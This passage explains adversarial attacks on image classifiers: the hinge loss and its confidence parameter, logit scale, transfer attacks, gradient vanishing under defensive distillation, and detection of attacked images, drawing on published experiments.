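A single weight c for a whole dataset would fail on some images and distort others more than necessary, but searching for a separate c for each image is slow. In Carlini's code, if the attack on an image first succeeds at c = 1, it has used four of the nine search rounds, and the other five narrow the range between 0.1 and 1 to a width of about 0.03. In the 2018 tests, the attack took more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images. Later methods avoid the search by adjusting the weight during a single run or by removing c altogether.

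### What the optimiser does at the corner

The hinge has no single gradient at its corner. The loss pushes outwards at full strength right up to the corner and contributes nothing past it, so an optimiser with a fixed step size can't settle there and keeps crossing the boundary.

Plain gradient descent on the one-dimensional example, with a step size of 0.01, illustrates this. Each step shrinks t by 2%, and before the boundary it also adds 0.02c. With c = 10, t settles into a cycle between about 1.96 and 2.16, crossing the boundary outwards every four or five steps. With c = 100, a single step moves t from 1.98 to 3.94, and t then takes 34 steps to return across the boundary.

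This is why the L2 attack keeps the closest successful image it finds instead of returning the final one. Even with c = 100, the image in the example passes through about 2.02 on its way back, which is 1% more than the minimum. A large c does much less harm in this example than on a real network, where it can also send the image in a poor direction.

In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) plotted the same behaviour for a classifier with two-dimensional inputs. The attack could fail when the weight was low, and when the weight was higher it could reach the best point, but only while swinging back and forth across the boundary. They regarded this swinging as wasted time and designed an attack that moves along the boundary instead.

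The swings die out if the steps shrink. In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) analysed the L2 attack with κ = 0 on networks whose logits are piecewise linear functions of the pixels. In this setting, if the step sizes fall towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, the attack converges to a stationary point, where no small move lowers the objective to first order.

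If a successful attack converges to a stationary point, that point must be on the decision boundary. Beyond the boundary, only the distortion term has a gradient, and this gradient is zero only at the original image, so no point there can be stationary. The attack may still not find the nearest point of the boundary, because there can be many stationary points.

Stopping at the boundary also makes the attack easier to detect. An attacked image is so close to the boundary that a second attack on it needs only a tiny change to alter the label again, while an untouched image usually needs a larger one. Rottmann and colleagues used the size of this change to detect attacked images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In their best result, a randomly chosen attacked image needed a smaller change than a randomly chosen clean image 99.73% of the time.

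### Two ways to write the hinge, and a small offset

Papers usually write the hinge as max(m, −κ), but Carlini's code computes max(m + κ, 0). The two differ only by a constant:

max(m, −κ) = max(m + κ, 0) − κ

Both losses have the same gradient as m while m is above −κ and zero gradient below it, so the optimiser takes exactly the same steps with either one if c is fixed during a run. Only the reported loss values differ, by κ before weighting.

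The constant can matter to code that reads those values. Carlini's program can optionally end a round early if the total objective has not dropped below 99.99% of its value at the previous check. This test works because the total can't be negative. With max(m, −κ) and a positive κ, the total could fall below zero, where 99.99% of a number is slightly higher than the number itself, so a stalled run would pass the test.

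At κ = 0, the minimum is exactly at a tie between two classes, so the input is not clearly misclassified. The code for the L0 version of the attack, *l0 attack*, therefore adds 0.01 to the gap inside the hinge, so the loss goes flat only when the wrong class leads by 0.01 logits. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes such a small offset as common practice to ensure the result is on the wrong side of the boundary. The offset increases the distortion only slightly. In the linear example, an offset of 0.01 moves the minimum from t = 2 to t = 2.005.

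### What happens without the distortion term

The hinge's stopping point is separate from the direction its logit gap provides. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) compared that direction with cross-entropy's on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, and cross-entropy did better.

They ran targeted attacks with no distortion term and no c. Each attack took 250 steps along the gradient of its loss, clipping the pixels to the valid range. For each of 1,000 adversarial examples per loss, they recorded how many steps the attack needed before the prediction first changed to the target, and how large the perturbation was at that moment. They compared four sources of gradient:

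- the cross-entropy of the target class
- the sign of that cross-entropy gradient, as in L∞ attacks
- the target's logit alone
- the logit gap, with κ = 20

One experiment multiplied every gradient by the same constant. The other rescaled each step so that the absolute pixel changes always had the same sum. The table gives the mean number of steps, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Loss | Same multiplier | Same step size |
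|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 (71) | 55 (28) |
| Sign of cross-entropy gradient | 80 (37) | 116 (52) |
| Target logit only | 134 (72) | 80 (47) |
| Logit gap, κ = 20 | 126 (73) | 95 (52) |

With steps of equal size, the sign version is the slowest and cross-entropy is the fastest. Cross-entropy also needed the smallest L2 change of the four. The sign version is fastest when the multiplier is the same, but only because taking the sign inflates the gradient, which makes its steps larger. The logit gap took more steps than the target logit alone but needed a smaller total change. Step counts are a poor guide to distortion here, partly because two steps with the same sum of pixel changes can have different L2 lengths.

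The experiment does not test the hinge's flat region. The prediction changes when the gap reaches zero, but with κ = 20 the hinge goes flat only once the target's logit leads by 20. Ozbulak and colleagues measured each image at its first success, which in effect gave all four losses the same stopping rule. Cross-entropy's main weakness in a minimum-distortion attack is that it keeps changing the image after success, and this could not affect the result.

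It is less clear why cross-entropy should have the better direction. A theorem by Ozbulak and colleagues confirms that the two losses have almost the same gradient while the model is confident in the original class, so their directions should be similar at the start.

Cross-entropy and the logit gap can behave differently later, when the model is unsure. Cross-entropy then pushes down all the rival classes in proportion to their probabilities, while the logit gap pushes down only the highest-scoring rival, which may change from step to step among 1,000 classes. The implementation may also have contributed to the difference. Ozbulak and colleagues gave the two logit gradients separate multipliers, adjusted to reach the 20-logit lead, so they may not have used the plain logit gap.

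They also trained networks to tell attacked images from originals. AlexNet, the weakest of these detectors, was right 59% of the time on cross-entropy attacks, 74% on logit-gap attacks, and 92% and 94% on the other two. The much deeper ResNet-152 was right at least 95% of the time on all four, so the first two attacks were no longer much harder to detect than the others.

The choice of loss made little difference to computing time. With equal steps, 250 iterations took 5.8 seconds with the logit gap and 5.6 seconds with cross-entropy. Ozbulak and colleagues concluded that Carlini and Wagner's attack is slow because of its extensive search, not its loss.

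### Clipping the loss in constrained solvers

A threshold also helps when the distortion is a constraint instead of a term in the sum, as in a fixed-budget attack. PGD can't handle every such constraint, because some distances, such as those that compare images by a neural network's internal features, have no simple projection. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a general-purpose solver called PyGRANSO, which lets the image exceed the limit temporarily while it tries to both improve the objective and reduce the violation.

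An unbounded loss upsets this balance because the solver maximises −m or the cross-entropy, and both can keep rising as the image moves further outside the limit. This gain can outweigh the growing violation for many iterations, so the solver keeps increasing the model's error on an image that isn't allowed and is slow to return to the permitted region.

Liang and colleagues therefore clipped the margin loss at 0.01. Once a wrong class's logit leads by that amount, the objective is constant and the solver can only reduce the violation. The clipped loss is min(−m, 0.01), which is the hinge with κ = 0.01 and the sign reversed. The L0 code uses the same threshold, but to ensure a clear error rather than to keep the objective from dominating.

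Cross-entropy has no equally natural place to stop. With K classes, a cross-entropy above ln K guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have more than 1/K. The 2022 paper set the cap at 10, which exceeds ln K for up to about 22,000 classes. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lowered it to ln K, which is about 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred.

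Even the lower cap is usually past the decision boundary. If only two of ten classes have non-negligible probability, the label changes when the correct class's probability falls below one half, at a cross-entropy of 0.69. The loss keeps rising until that probability reaches one tenth, where the other class's logit is 2.2 higher than the correct class's. With the cap at 10, the gap would have to reach about 10.

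The 2023 paper illustrates the effect of clipping with an L2 attack on one CIFAR-10 image. Without clipping, the solver moved slowly towards the permitted region under either loss. With clipping, it found a valid solution within a few iterations. A single example does not measure the average speed-up.

The margin loss still succeeded more often than cross-entropy when both were clipped. In the 2022 paper, the solver attacked images from a hundred-class subset of ImageNet under a limit on perceptual distance. It succeeded within the limit on every image with the margin loss and on 93.6% with cross-entropy. A penalty method for the same task succeeded on 97.0% with the margin loss and 80.5% with cross-entropy.

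Under an L∞ limit, the 2023 version of the solver reduced accuracy on this subset from 75.0% to 47.7% with the margin loss, but only to 73.9% with cross-entropy. The 2022 version, which had the higher cap, reduced accuracy to 56.6% with cross-entropy. Other parts of the method also changed between the two papers, so the lower cap may not be why cross-entropy did worse in 2023. Liang and colleagues suspected in 2022 that cross-entropy was badly scaled for the solver, and stopping it nearer the boundary evidently did not fix that.

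## How far past the decision boundary should an attack push?

How far an attack should push depends on how the adversarial example will be used. If it only has to fool one known model with the least distortion, the attack should stop at the boundary, with κ = 0, although rounding, noise or a small counter-perturbation can then restore the correct label. A larger κ makes the example more robust to such changes and more likely to fool a model that the attacker can't inspect, but it adds distortion and can produce logits that no ordinary image has. For targeted attacks on unseen models under a fixed distortion limit, losses that keep pushing long after the source model is fooled have worked better in experiments.

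### What each logit of confidence costs

The hinge goes flat at m = −κ. Suppose the gap starts at m₀ and falls at a steady rate ‖∇m‖ for each unit of L2 distance, as in the linear example above. The attack then needs

distortion = (m₀ + κ) / ‖∇m‖

so each extra logit of confidence costs 1/‖∇m‖. For the L∞ distance, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because every pixel can move at once. The smallest penalty weight that works also rises with κ, to 2(m₀ + κ)/‖∇m‖².

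In an attack with a fixed L2 budget ε, the same relation limits the lead to ε‖∇m‖ − m₀. If κ is larger than this, the hinge never goes flat and behaves like a margin loss without a threshold.

How far a given κ pushes the attack past the boundary also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a model's logits by 100 leaves every label and decision boundary unchanged but makes the gap and its gradient 100 times larger. The table shows the effect on the linear example, m = 4 − 2t.

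| κ | Distortion, original logits | Distortion, logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.025 |
| 20 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 22 | 2.2 |

At κ = 0 the scale makes no difference. At κ = 20 the attack goes six times as far as necessary on the first model and only 5% too far on the second.

Real models can differ by nearly this much. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of each image's logits and found an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one trained with defensive distillation, a defence that enlarges the logits as a side effect. A lead of 20 requires the absolute logits to sum to at least 20, which is over three times the first average but only about 4% of the second. A value of κ taken from one paper may therefore be extreme on one model and trivial on another, unless the loss divides the gap by some other difference between logits.

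### Examples that stop at the boundary

With κ = 0, the finished image is almost exactly on the boundary, so tiny later changes can flip its label. Saving it as an 8-bit image rounds every pixel to a multiple of 1/255. If the rounding errors are independent, they typically shift the logit gap by about 0.0011 times the length of its gradient, or about 0.045 logits for a gradient of length 40. Rounding would then undo roughly half of the examples exactly on a flat boundary, but very few with a gap of 0.2. Carlini and Wagner used a pixel-by-pixel search to repair rounded images, and it worked on every one in their tests.

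An adversarial example needs a larger lead to survive larger disturbances. A lead of κ puts the image a distance of κ/‖∇m‖ beyond the boundary, and a counter-perturbation must cover that distance to undo the attack. In the linear case, each extra unit of distance past the boundary therefore requires one more unit of distortion.

Random noise covers that distance inefficiently. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, uniform noise of up to 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1 but typically moves the image only about 0.018 along any given direction. A deliberate counter-perturbation can use its whole length to move the image toward the boundary.

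Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, tested both kinds of disturbance on CIFAR-10. They attacked images under an L∞ limit of 8/255, then changed each attacked image again by up to the same amount before classifying it. Their counter-perturbation takes 20 gradient steps to raise the sum of the cross-entropies of all ten classes. This sum is smallest when the model gives every class equal probability, so raising it moves the image towards a confident prediction. For adversarially trained networks, that prediction is usually correct, because the correct class's score is less sensitive to the pixels than the wrong class's score.

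On an ordinary network, adding random noise to the attacked images reversed most of the errors caused by attacks that stop near the boundary. The noise raised accuracy from 0.83% to 74.57% against DeepFool, and from 0.04% to 84.37% against FAB, a later minimum-distortion attack. Accuracy on clean images with the same noise was 91.32%, so the noise removed nearly all of FAB's effect. If the boundary were flat, noise would correct only about half of the wrong labels, which suggests that the region of wrong labels near these images is thin. Accuracy stayed at zero against PGD with cross-entropy, which keeps pushing after the label changes.

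The next table shows robust accuracy on a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Higher accuracy after the disturbance means the attack was more fragile.

| Attack | No disturbance | Random noise | Counter-perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.83% | 56.03% | 58.99% |
| Margin loss, no threshold | 54.47% | 58.65% | 69.98% |
| DeepFool | 58.15% | 65.48% | 71.30% |
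| FAB | 53.56% | 69.33% | 74.31% |

The margin loss fooled the network on 1.4 percentage points more of the images than PGD with cross-entropy, but the counter-perturbation undid far more of its examples, restoring 15.5 points of accuracy against the margin loss and 3.2 against PGD. A few extra borderline successes can't explain a difference that large. The pattern held on all eight adversarially trained networks in the main CIFAR-10 results, where the counter-perturbation restored 5.7 to 16.0 points against the margin loss and 1.1 to 3.8 against PGD.

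Wu and colleagues' formula for this margin loss has no threshold, so a threshold can't be the cause. They suggest that the attack relies on raising the score of one wrong class, so it loses its effect when the defence lowers that score. The correct class may be a close second and then become the prediction. Cross-entropy attacks don't always withstand the defence better, though. Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD reduced accuracy to 55.08% with cross-entropy and 53.09% with a targeted, rescaled logit gap. After the counter-perturbation, the figures were 62.24% and 62.22%, so the two losses were almost equally strong.

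### Confident examples fool other models

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model that the attacker did not use to make it. Carlini and Wagner proposed a large κ mainly to make examples transfer. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set, attacked one with κ between 0 and 40, and tested the resulting examples on the other. The success rate rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20.

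Carlini and Wagner then repeated the test with a distilled network as the second model. The examples still transferred, but success reached 100% only at κ = 40. Defensive distillation had blocked earlier attacks that needed the distilled network's gradients, but this attack never used them. They therefore recommended testing any new defence by making high-confidence examples on an unprotected model and checking whether those examples still work on the protected one.

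The linear picture shows why confidence helps. Let θ be the angle between the two models' gap gradients, and suppose that the boundary is equally far from the image in both. Moving the image a distance t along the first gradient moves it only t · cos θ towards the second boundary. To cross both, the attack needs

κ ≥ m₀ · (1/cos θ − 1)

where m₀ is the starting gap on the first model. With cos θ = 0.5, κ must equal the starting gap, which doubles the distortion. With cos θ = 0.1 it must be nine times the starting gap, and if the gradients are perpendicular, no κ is enough.

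The attack measures κ on the first network, and the scale of the second model's logits doesn't appear in this condition. The distilled network's large logits therefore can't explain why it needed κ = 40. In Carlini and Wagner's separate attacks with random targets, the average L2 distance was 2.2 on the distilled MNIST network and 1.76 on the ordinary one, so a more distant boundary may explain part of the increase. The rest may come from less closely aligned gradients.

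This experiment gives limited guidance for choosing κ. It used small networks of one design on an easy dataset, and Carlini and Wagner do not report how much distortion each value of κ added.

### Logits that no real image has

Adversarial examples can be detectable at both ends of the κ scale. Rottmann and colleagues detected κ = 0 examples by their closeness to the decision boundary. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, looked for high-κ examples by checking for a top logit higher than any genuine image produces.

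Softmax hides how large such logits are because, with limited decimal precision, a model's reported confidence reaches 100% and stays there however much further the top logit rises. In one example, a ResNet-50 network labelled three altered pictures of an arctic fox "radio" with 100% confidence, although their top logits were very different. Ozbulak and colleagues also attacked the network 1,000 times with κ = 40. On average, confidence reached 100% early in the 100 steps, while the top logit kept rising.

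Their detector sets a separate limit for each class:

1. Collect the top logits of the training images that the model correctly assigns to the class.
2. Find the quartiles Q1 and Q3, which cut off the lowest and highest quarters of these values.
3. Flag any new image whose top logit is above Q3 + k · (Q3 − Q1).

With k = 3, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images on any of five networks. Ozbulak and colleagues then adjusted k for each network, to values between 2.2 and 4.9, so that the detector flagged no genuine images. They chose these values using the test images as well as the training images, so new images could still cause a few false alarms.

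The paper estimates the detector's coverage from 500 adversarial examples for each of ten classes, using the highest logit reached in each class. On average, the share of the range from zero to that logit that lay above the detector's limit was 26% on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10, and between 75% and 89% on ImageNet. These figures measure how much of the logit range the detector covers, although the paper describes them as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected. With a highest logit of 200 and a limit of 40, the figure is 80%, but the detector would catch nothing if every attack stopped at a logit of 30.

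Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the detector's limits can stay below them. A moderate κ helps but doesn't guarantee evasion, because the hinge controls the top logit's lead over the second, while the detector checks the top logit itself. If the limit were 50, the detector would flag an image with logits of 60 and 55, even though the lead is 5. To be sure of evading it, the attacker would have to cap the top logit directly. The detector is therefore best used as a first filter that takes little compute, which is how Ozbulak and colleagues present it.

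### Should an attack on an unseen model stop at all?

Most transfer attacks on ImageNet use a fixed budget, usually an L∞ limit of 16/255. The objective has no distortion term, so the attacker gains nothing by stopping early. Once the hinge loss goes flat, the remaining steps are wasted, even though a larger margin might carry the image across another model's boundary.

Targeted cross-entropy has no flat region, but its gradient shrinks toward zero once the attack succeeds. In a two-class model, the derivative with respect to the target's logit falls to 0.0067 when that logit leads by 5, and to about 0.000000002 when it leads by 20. The gradient of untargeted cross-entropy doesn't shrink in this way.

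Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked the logits of 50 targeted examples during an attack on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target logit's lead grew quickly and then stalled, as later steps lowered the leading logits together.

The logit loss, −Z_t, which Zhao, Liu and Larson proposed in 2021, is a simple way to remove the ceiling. Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is always −1, as *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) points out, so the push does not weaken as that logit grows. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier studies had made targeted transfer look harder than it is by stopping after a few steps.

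However, the logit loss ignores the other classes. If the target's logit rises from 20 to 30 while another class's rises from 10 to 25, the loss improves by 10 but the target's lead falls from 10 to 5. Weng and colleagues saw the other leading logits rise considerably during long attacks, although the target's lead grew too. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) lists a "restoring effect" as a second obstacle to targeted transfer, alongside the fading gradient. Attacks that address this effect push the image away from its original class, or push down every label the model is highly confident in.

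An unbounded loss can also outweigh other terms in the objective. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) added a term that rewards similar internal features in the whole image and a crop of it. This term improved attacks based on the logit loss only slightly. The paper attributes this to the logit loss growing without limit while the similarity term is bounded.

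### Temperature as a softer threshold

Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy but divided all the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. If the push normally fades at a lead of 10, it now fades at a lead of 10T. Multiplied by T, which doesn't change the direction of the gradient, the loss is

T · log(1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp((Z_i − Z_t)/T))

As T approaches zero, this expression becomes max(m, 0), the hinge with κ = 0. As T grows, the loss compares the target's logit with the average of all the logits, which is nearly the logit loss. Raising T therefore has much the same effect as raising κ, except that the gradient shrinks gradually instead of dropping abruptly to zero.

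Weng and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, each with an assigned target label, for 300 steps. Every attack used momentum, smoothed gradients, and random resizing and padding. The table shows how often DenseNet-121, a network the attacker did not use, gave the target label. Each column is for a different source model.

| Loss | Source: ResNet-50 | Source: VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 0.1% |
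| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 13.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 50 | 72.7% | 14.5% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 13.9% |

The loss closest to a hinge with κ = 0 transferred worst from both sources. Success rose steeply as the fade moved further out, then levelled off. On ResNet-50 it fell by about five points between T = 5 and T = 50, possibly because a high temperature diverts part of the attack to lowering the scores of hundreds of classes that the model was never likely to predict.

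The fading gradient is the usual explanation for these results, but it may be incomplete. The attacks move each pixel according to the sign of an accumulated gradient, so a smaller gradient doesn't mean a smaller step. Large early gradients could outweigh small later ones in the accumulated total, but the standard momentum formula, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divides each gradient by its size before adding it.

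Temperature also changes the gradient's direction, because cross-entropy pushes against each rival class in proportion to its probability. At T = 1, once the attack has succeeded, a few rivals usually have almost all the remaining probability. A higher temperature spreads the push over many more classes, which may matter when another model ranks the rivals differently.

If direction is what matters, a hinge with a huge κ might not transfer much better than ordinary cross-entropy, because it pushes against only one rival class at a time. Weng and colleagues did not include the plain logit gap among their losses, so their results don't settle this.

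### Margin-based calibration

The best temperature differs from model to model, as the two columns show. Weng and colleagues therefore tried dividing the logits at each step by the current gap between the two highest. Once the target has the highest logit, this division makes its lead over the runner-up exactly 1, however large the real lead is. The target's probability can't exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, so the attack keeps pushing. The code must treat the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, the gradient would do nothing to increase the target's lead over the runner-up.

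They also tested an angle-based loss, which aligns the image's final-layer features with the target class's weights, and Po+Trip, an earlier replacement for cross-entropy. The next table again gives success on DenseNet-121. The last column is for a separate test that used ResNet-50 as the source and the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes as the target.

| Loss | ResNet-50, 20 steps | ResNet-50, 300 steps | VGG-16, 300 steps | Lowest-ranked target |
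|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0% | 42.7% | 0.3% | 7.0% |
| Po+Trip | 27.9% | 54.8% | 0.5% | not tested |
| Logit loss | 31.4% | 71.8% | 13.9% | 52.4% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 33.3% | 77.8% | 7.8% | 58.8% |
| Margin-based calibration | 33.3% | 76.5% | 14.5% | 23.0% |
| Angle-based loss | 38.9% | 77.2% | 0.5% | 66.3% |

Cross-entropy was about six points behind T = 5 after 20 steps and 35 points behind after 300. Comparisons that use short attacks therefore miss most of the difference between these losses.

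Margin-based calibration was close to the best from both source models without any tuning, but it did poorly on the lowest-ranked targets. This may be because, until the target ranks first, the divisor is the gap between two other classes, which does not measure the target's progress. On 100 images sent to Google's commercial image-recognition service, the logit loss succeeded 16 times, T = 5 succeeded 15 times and margin-based calibration 12 times, but these differences are too small to rank the losses. The 2024 follow-up on normalised calibration describes the need to choose a calibration for each source model as a drawback, and normalises the logits instead.

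### The loss matters less than the input transformation

All these comparisons included random resizing and padding. Such transformations alter the image before each gradient calculation so that the attack can't rely on quirks of the source model. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) show in *S4ST* how much these transformations matter. They kept margin-based calibration as the loss, made examples on ResNet-50 in 900 steps, and tested them on 14 other models. The table gives the average targeted success rate.

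| Input transformation | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 22.4% |
| Rendering the image on 3D objects (ODI) | 58.1% |
| Scaling, colour changes and block-wise scaling (S4ST) | 83.0% |

Without a transformation, then, a loss designed for transfer achieved almost nothing. Liu and colleagues report the same for other specialised losses. When they compared transformations under one loss, gradient size was only weakly related to transfer, which is further reason to doubt that fading gradients are the whole problem.

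Recent work has continued to improve the input side. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) combines plain cross-entropy with a method that attacks many regions of the image at once. Wang and colleagues tested it in their 2026 benchmark, which gives every targeted attack the same source model, an L∞ limit of 16/255 and 300 steps. Averaged over the seven ordinary networks other than the source, Everywhere succeeded on 54% of images and ODI on 22%. L2T, which learns a combination of transformations during the attack, reached 78%, although Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the state of the art. Some methods also add their own loss terms, so the benchmark doesn't completely isolate the effect of the transformation.

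Their untargeted tests compare the two approaches more directly. A momentum attack with cross-entropy had an average success rate of 38.3% over 13 models and defences, including the source model. The best replacement for the loss raised this to 71.6%, and the best transformation raised it to 91.2%. But the replacement losses act on the network's internal features instead of its logits. Some transformations also need several gradient calculations per step, so the attacks did not all use the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues also warn that many papers omit strong earlier attacks from their comparisons, which makes new methods look better than they are.

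The loss still matters once a transformation is in place, since adding temperature raised success from 42.7% to 77.8%, but the choice among losses that keep pushing past the boundary matters less. When Weng and colleagues replaced the logit loss in ODI, the average success of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to nine other models rose from 53.4% to 55.5% with T = 5 and to 57.2% with margin-based calibration. Average success for attacks from Inception-v3 went from 16.9% to 17.7% and 16.3%, respectively.

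## Why does cross-entropy stall, and what does a margin loss repair?

An untargeted cross-entropy attack stalls on a very confident model because every term of its gradient has the probability of a wrong class as a factor. In 32-bit arithmetic those probabilities can round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow even when adversarial examples are close by. A margin loss avoids this problem because the gradient of the logit gap contains no probabilities. Dividing the logits by a suitable number also restores the gradient, but the model may still correctly classify the point with the highest cross-entropy, a problem that a margin loss also avoids.

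### How confidence removes the gradient

Croce and Hein write the gradient of the correct class's cross-entropy with respect to the pixels as

∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇Z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇Z_i

The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_y is the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, and the formula becomes

∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇Z_i − ∇Z_y)

Each term in the cross-entropy gradient points in the direction that raises one wrong class's logit relative to the correct class's, weighted by the wrong class's probability p_i. If the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least m, then p_i / p_y = exp(Z_i − Z_y) ≤ e^−m. Since p_y ≤ 1, no weight can exceed e^−m. An attacker using the margin loss instead follows ∇Z_j − ∇Z_y, where j is the highest-scoring wrong class, and this direction has weight 1 at any level of confidence.

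| Gap m | Largest possible weight, cross-entropy | Weight, margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1 |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to 0 | 1 |

The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, or e^−103.3. At a gap of 110, the computer therefore stores every wrong class's probability as 0 and the correct class's as 1, and the gradient it computes is exactly zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding limits as a gap of 16.6 for 16-bit numbers and 744.4 for 64-bit numbers. Higher precision therefore raises the limit, but a model with large enough logits can still exceed it.

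L∞ PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient alone does not stop it. A pixel stays unchanged only if its stored gradient is exactly zero. In a minimum-distortion attack, the gradient's size matters well before it reaches zero, because the distortion term can outweigh the loss.

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-Point Errors*, blame rounding as well as underflow, and they point out in their slides that many gaps are well below the underflow limit. The gradient formula shows how rounding can do harm at these smaller gaps. Just below 1, 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. The term (p_y − 1)∇Z_y is then zero, while the leading rival's probability, about 4 × 10⁻⁸, is still stored. In code that uses the first version of the formula, the gradient keeps the term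 that raises the rival's logit but loses the one that lowers the correct class's. This changes the direction of the step, and taking the gradient's sign does not correct it.

Targeted cross-entropy does not have this weakness. The comparison of seven objectives showed that its gradient is close to full strength while the model is confident in a class other than the target.

### Defensive distillation

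An early defence made gradients vanish in this way, although its designers had intended to smooth the model. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a temperature T before softmax.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing its logits by T.
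4. Use the second network without the division.

During training, Z/T has to be large enough to fit the labels, so Z grows to about T times its usual size. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this with T = 100, which made the logits roughly 80 times larger. In most cases the wrong classes' probabilities rounded to zero.

In the defence's original tests on MNIST, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at temperature T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the older attacks failed, but their logit-hinge attacks succeeded on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for all three distances. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the L2 distance to the adversarial examples. Raising the temperature had therefore disabled the older attacks without moving the decision boundary further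 away.

Distillation did increase distortion. With random targets on CIFAR-10, the average L2 change was 0.60 for the distilled network and 0.33 for the ordinary one, an 82% increase. This is not negligible, but Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, which is fair compared with the original claim of near-immunity.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" gives two ways to repair the L-BFGS attack, which fails on defensively distilled networks. One replaces cross-entropy with a hinge loss on the logits. The other keeps cross-entropy but divides the logits by the distillation temperature T. Since the second repair also works, the failure came from the scale of the logits.

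L-BFGS's failure is surprising because it is a targeted attack and should not have lost its gradient. The likely cause is the order of the calculation. Code that computes the target's probability p_t before taking the logarithm multiplies 1/p_t by the gradient of p_t, and this product is undefined when both p_t and its gradient round to zero. Computing the log-probability directly from the logits avoids this problem.

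Two other attacks failed for different reasons. The fast gradient sign attack, which takes a single step, still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. A version of the saliency-map attack JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time, failed even though it used logits. It skips a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 if the same change would raise the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class has no chance of being predicted. Larger logits make such irrelevant changes larger too. So an attack that uses logits also has to compare the classes that decide the label, as the logit gap does.

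### A test that changes only the scale

Croce and Hein isolated the effect of logit scale on a CIFAR-10 network that Matan Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 as a robust model. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and each time ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, under an L∞ limit of 0.031. Rescaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so the true robust accuracy is the same in all four cases, and any difference in measured accuracy is an error of the attack.

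With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the attack far stronger. Yu and colleagues later tested the same network with both losses. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.12% after a 100-step cross-entropy attack, so it seemed almost immune. The same attack with the margin loss reduced accuracy to 40.07%.

Always dividing the logits by a very large number is not a safe rule, because the attack then gives classes it has little chance of reaching as much weight as the closest competing class. A very high temperature causes the same problem in transfer attacks.

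Croce and Hein also note that the margin loss depends on the scale of the logits, so a defender could in principle shrink them until its gradient vanishes too. The defender would have to shrink them by an extreme factor, because the margin gradient shrinks only in proportion to the logits, whereas the cross-entropy gradient shrinks exponentially as the logits grow. Croce and Hein's logit-ratio loss divides the margin by another difference between logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it.

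### When the highest cross-entropy is at a correct prediction

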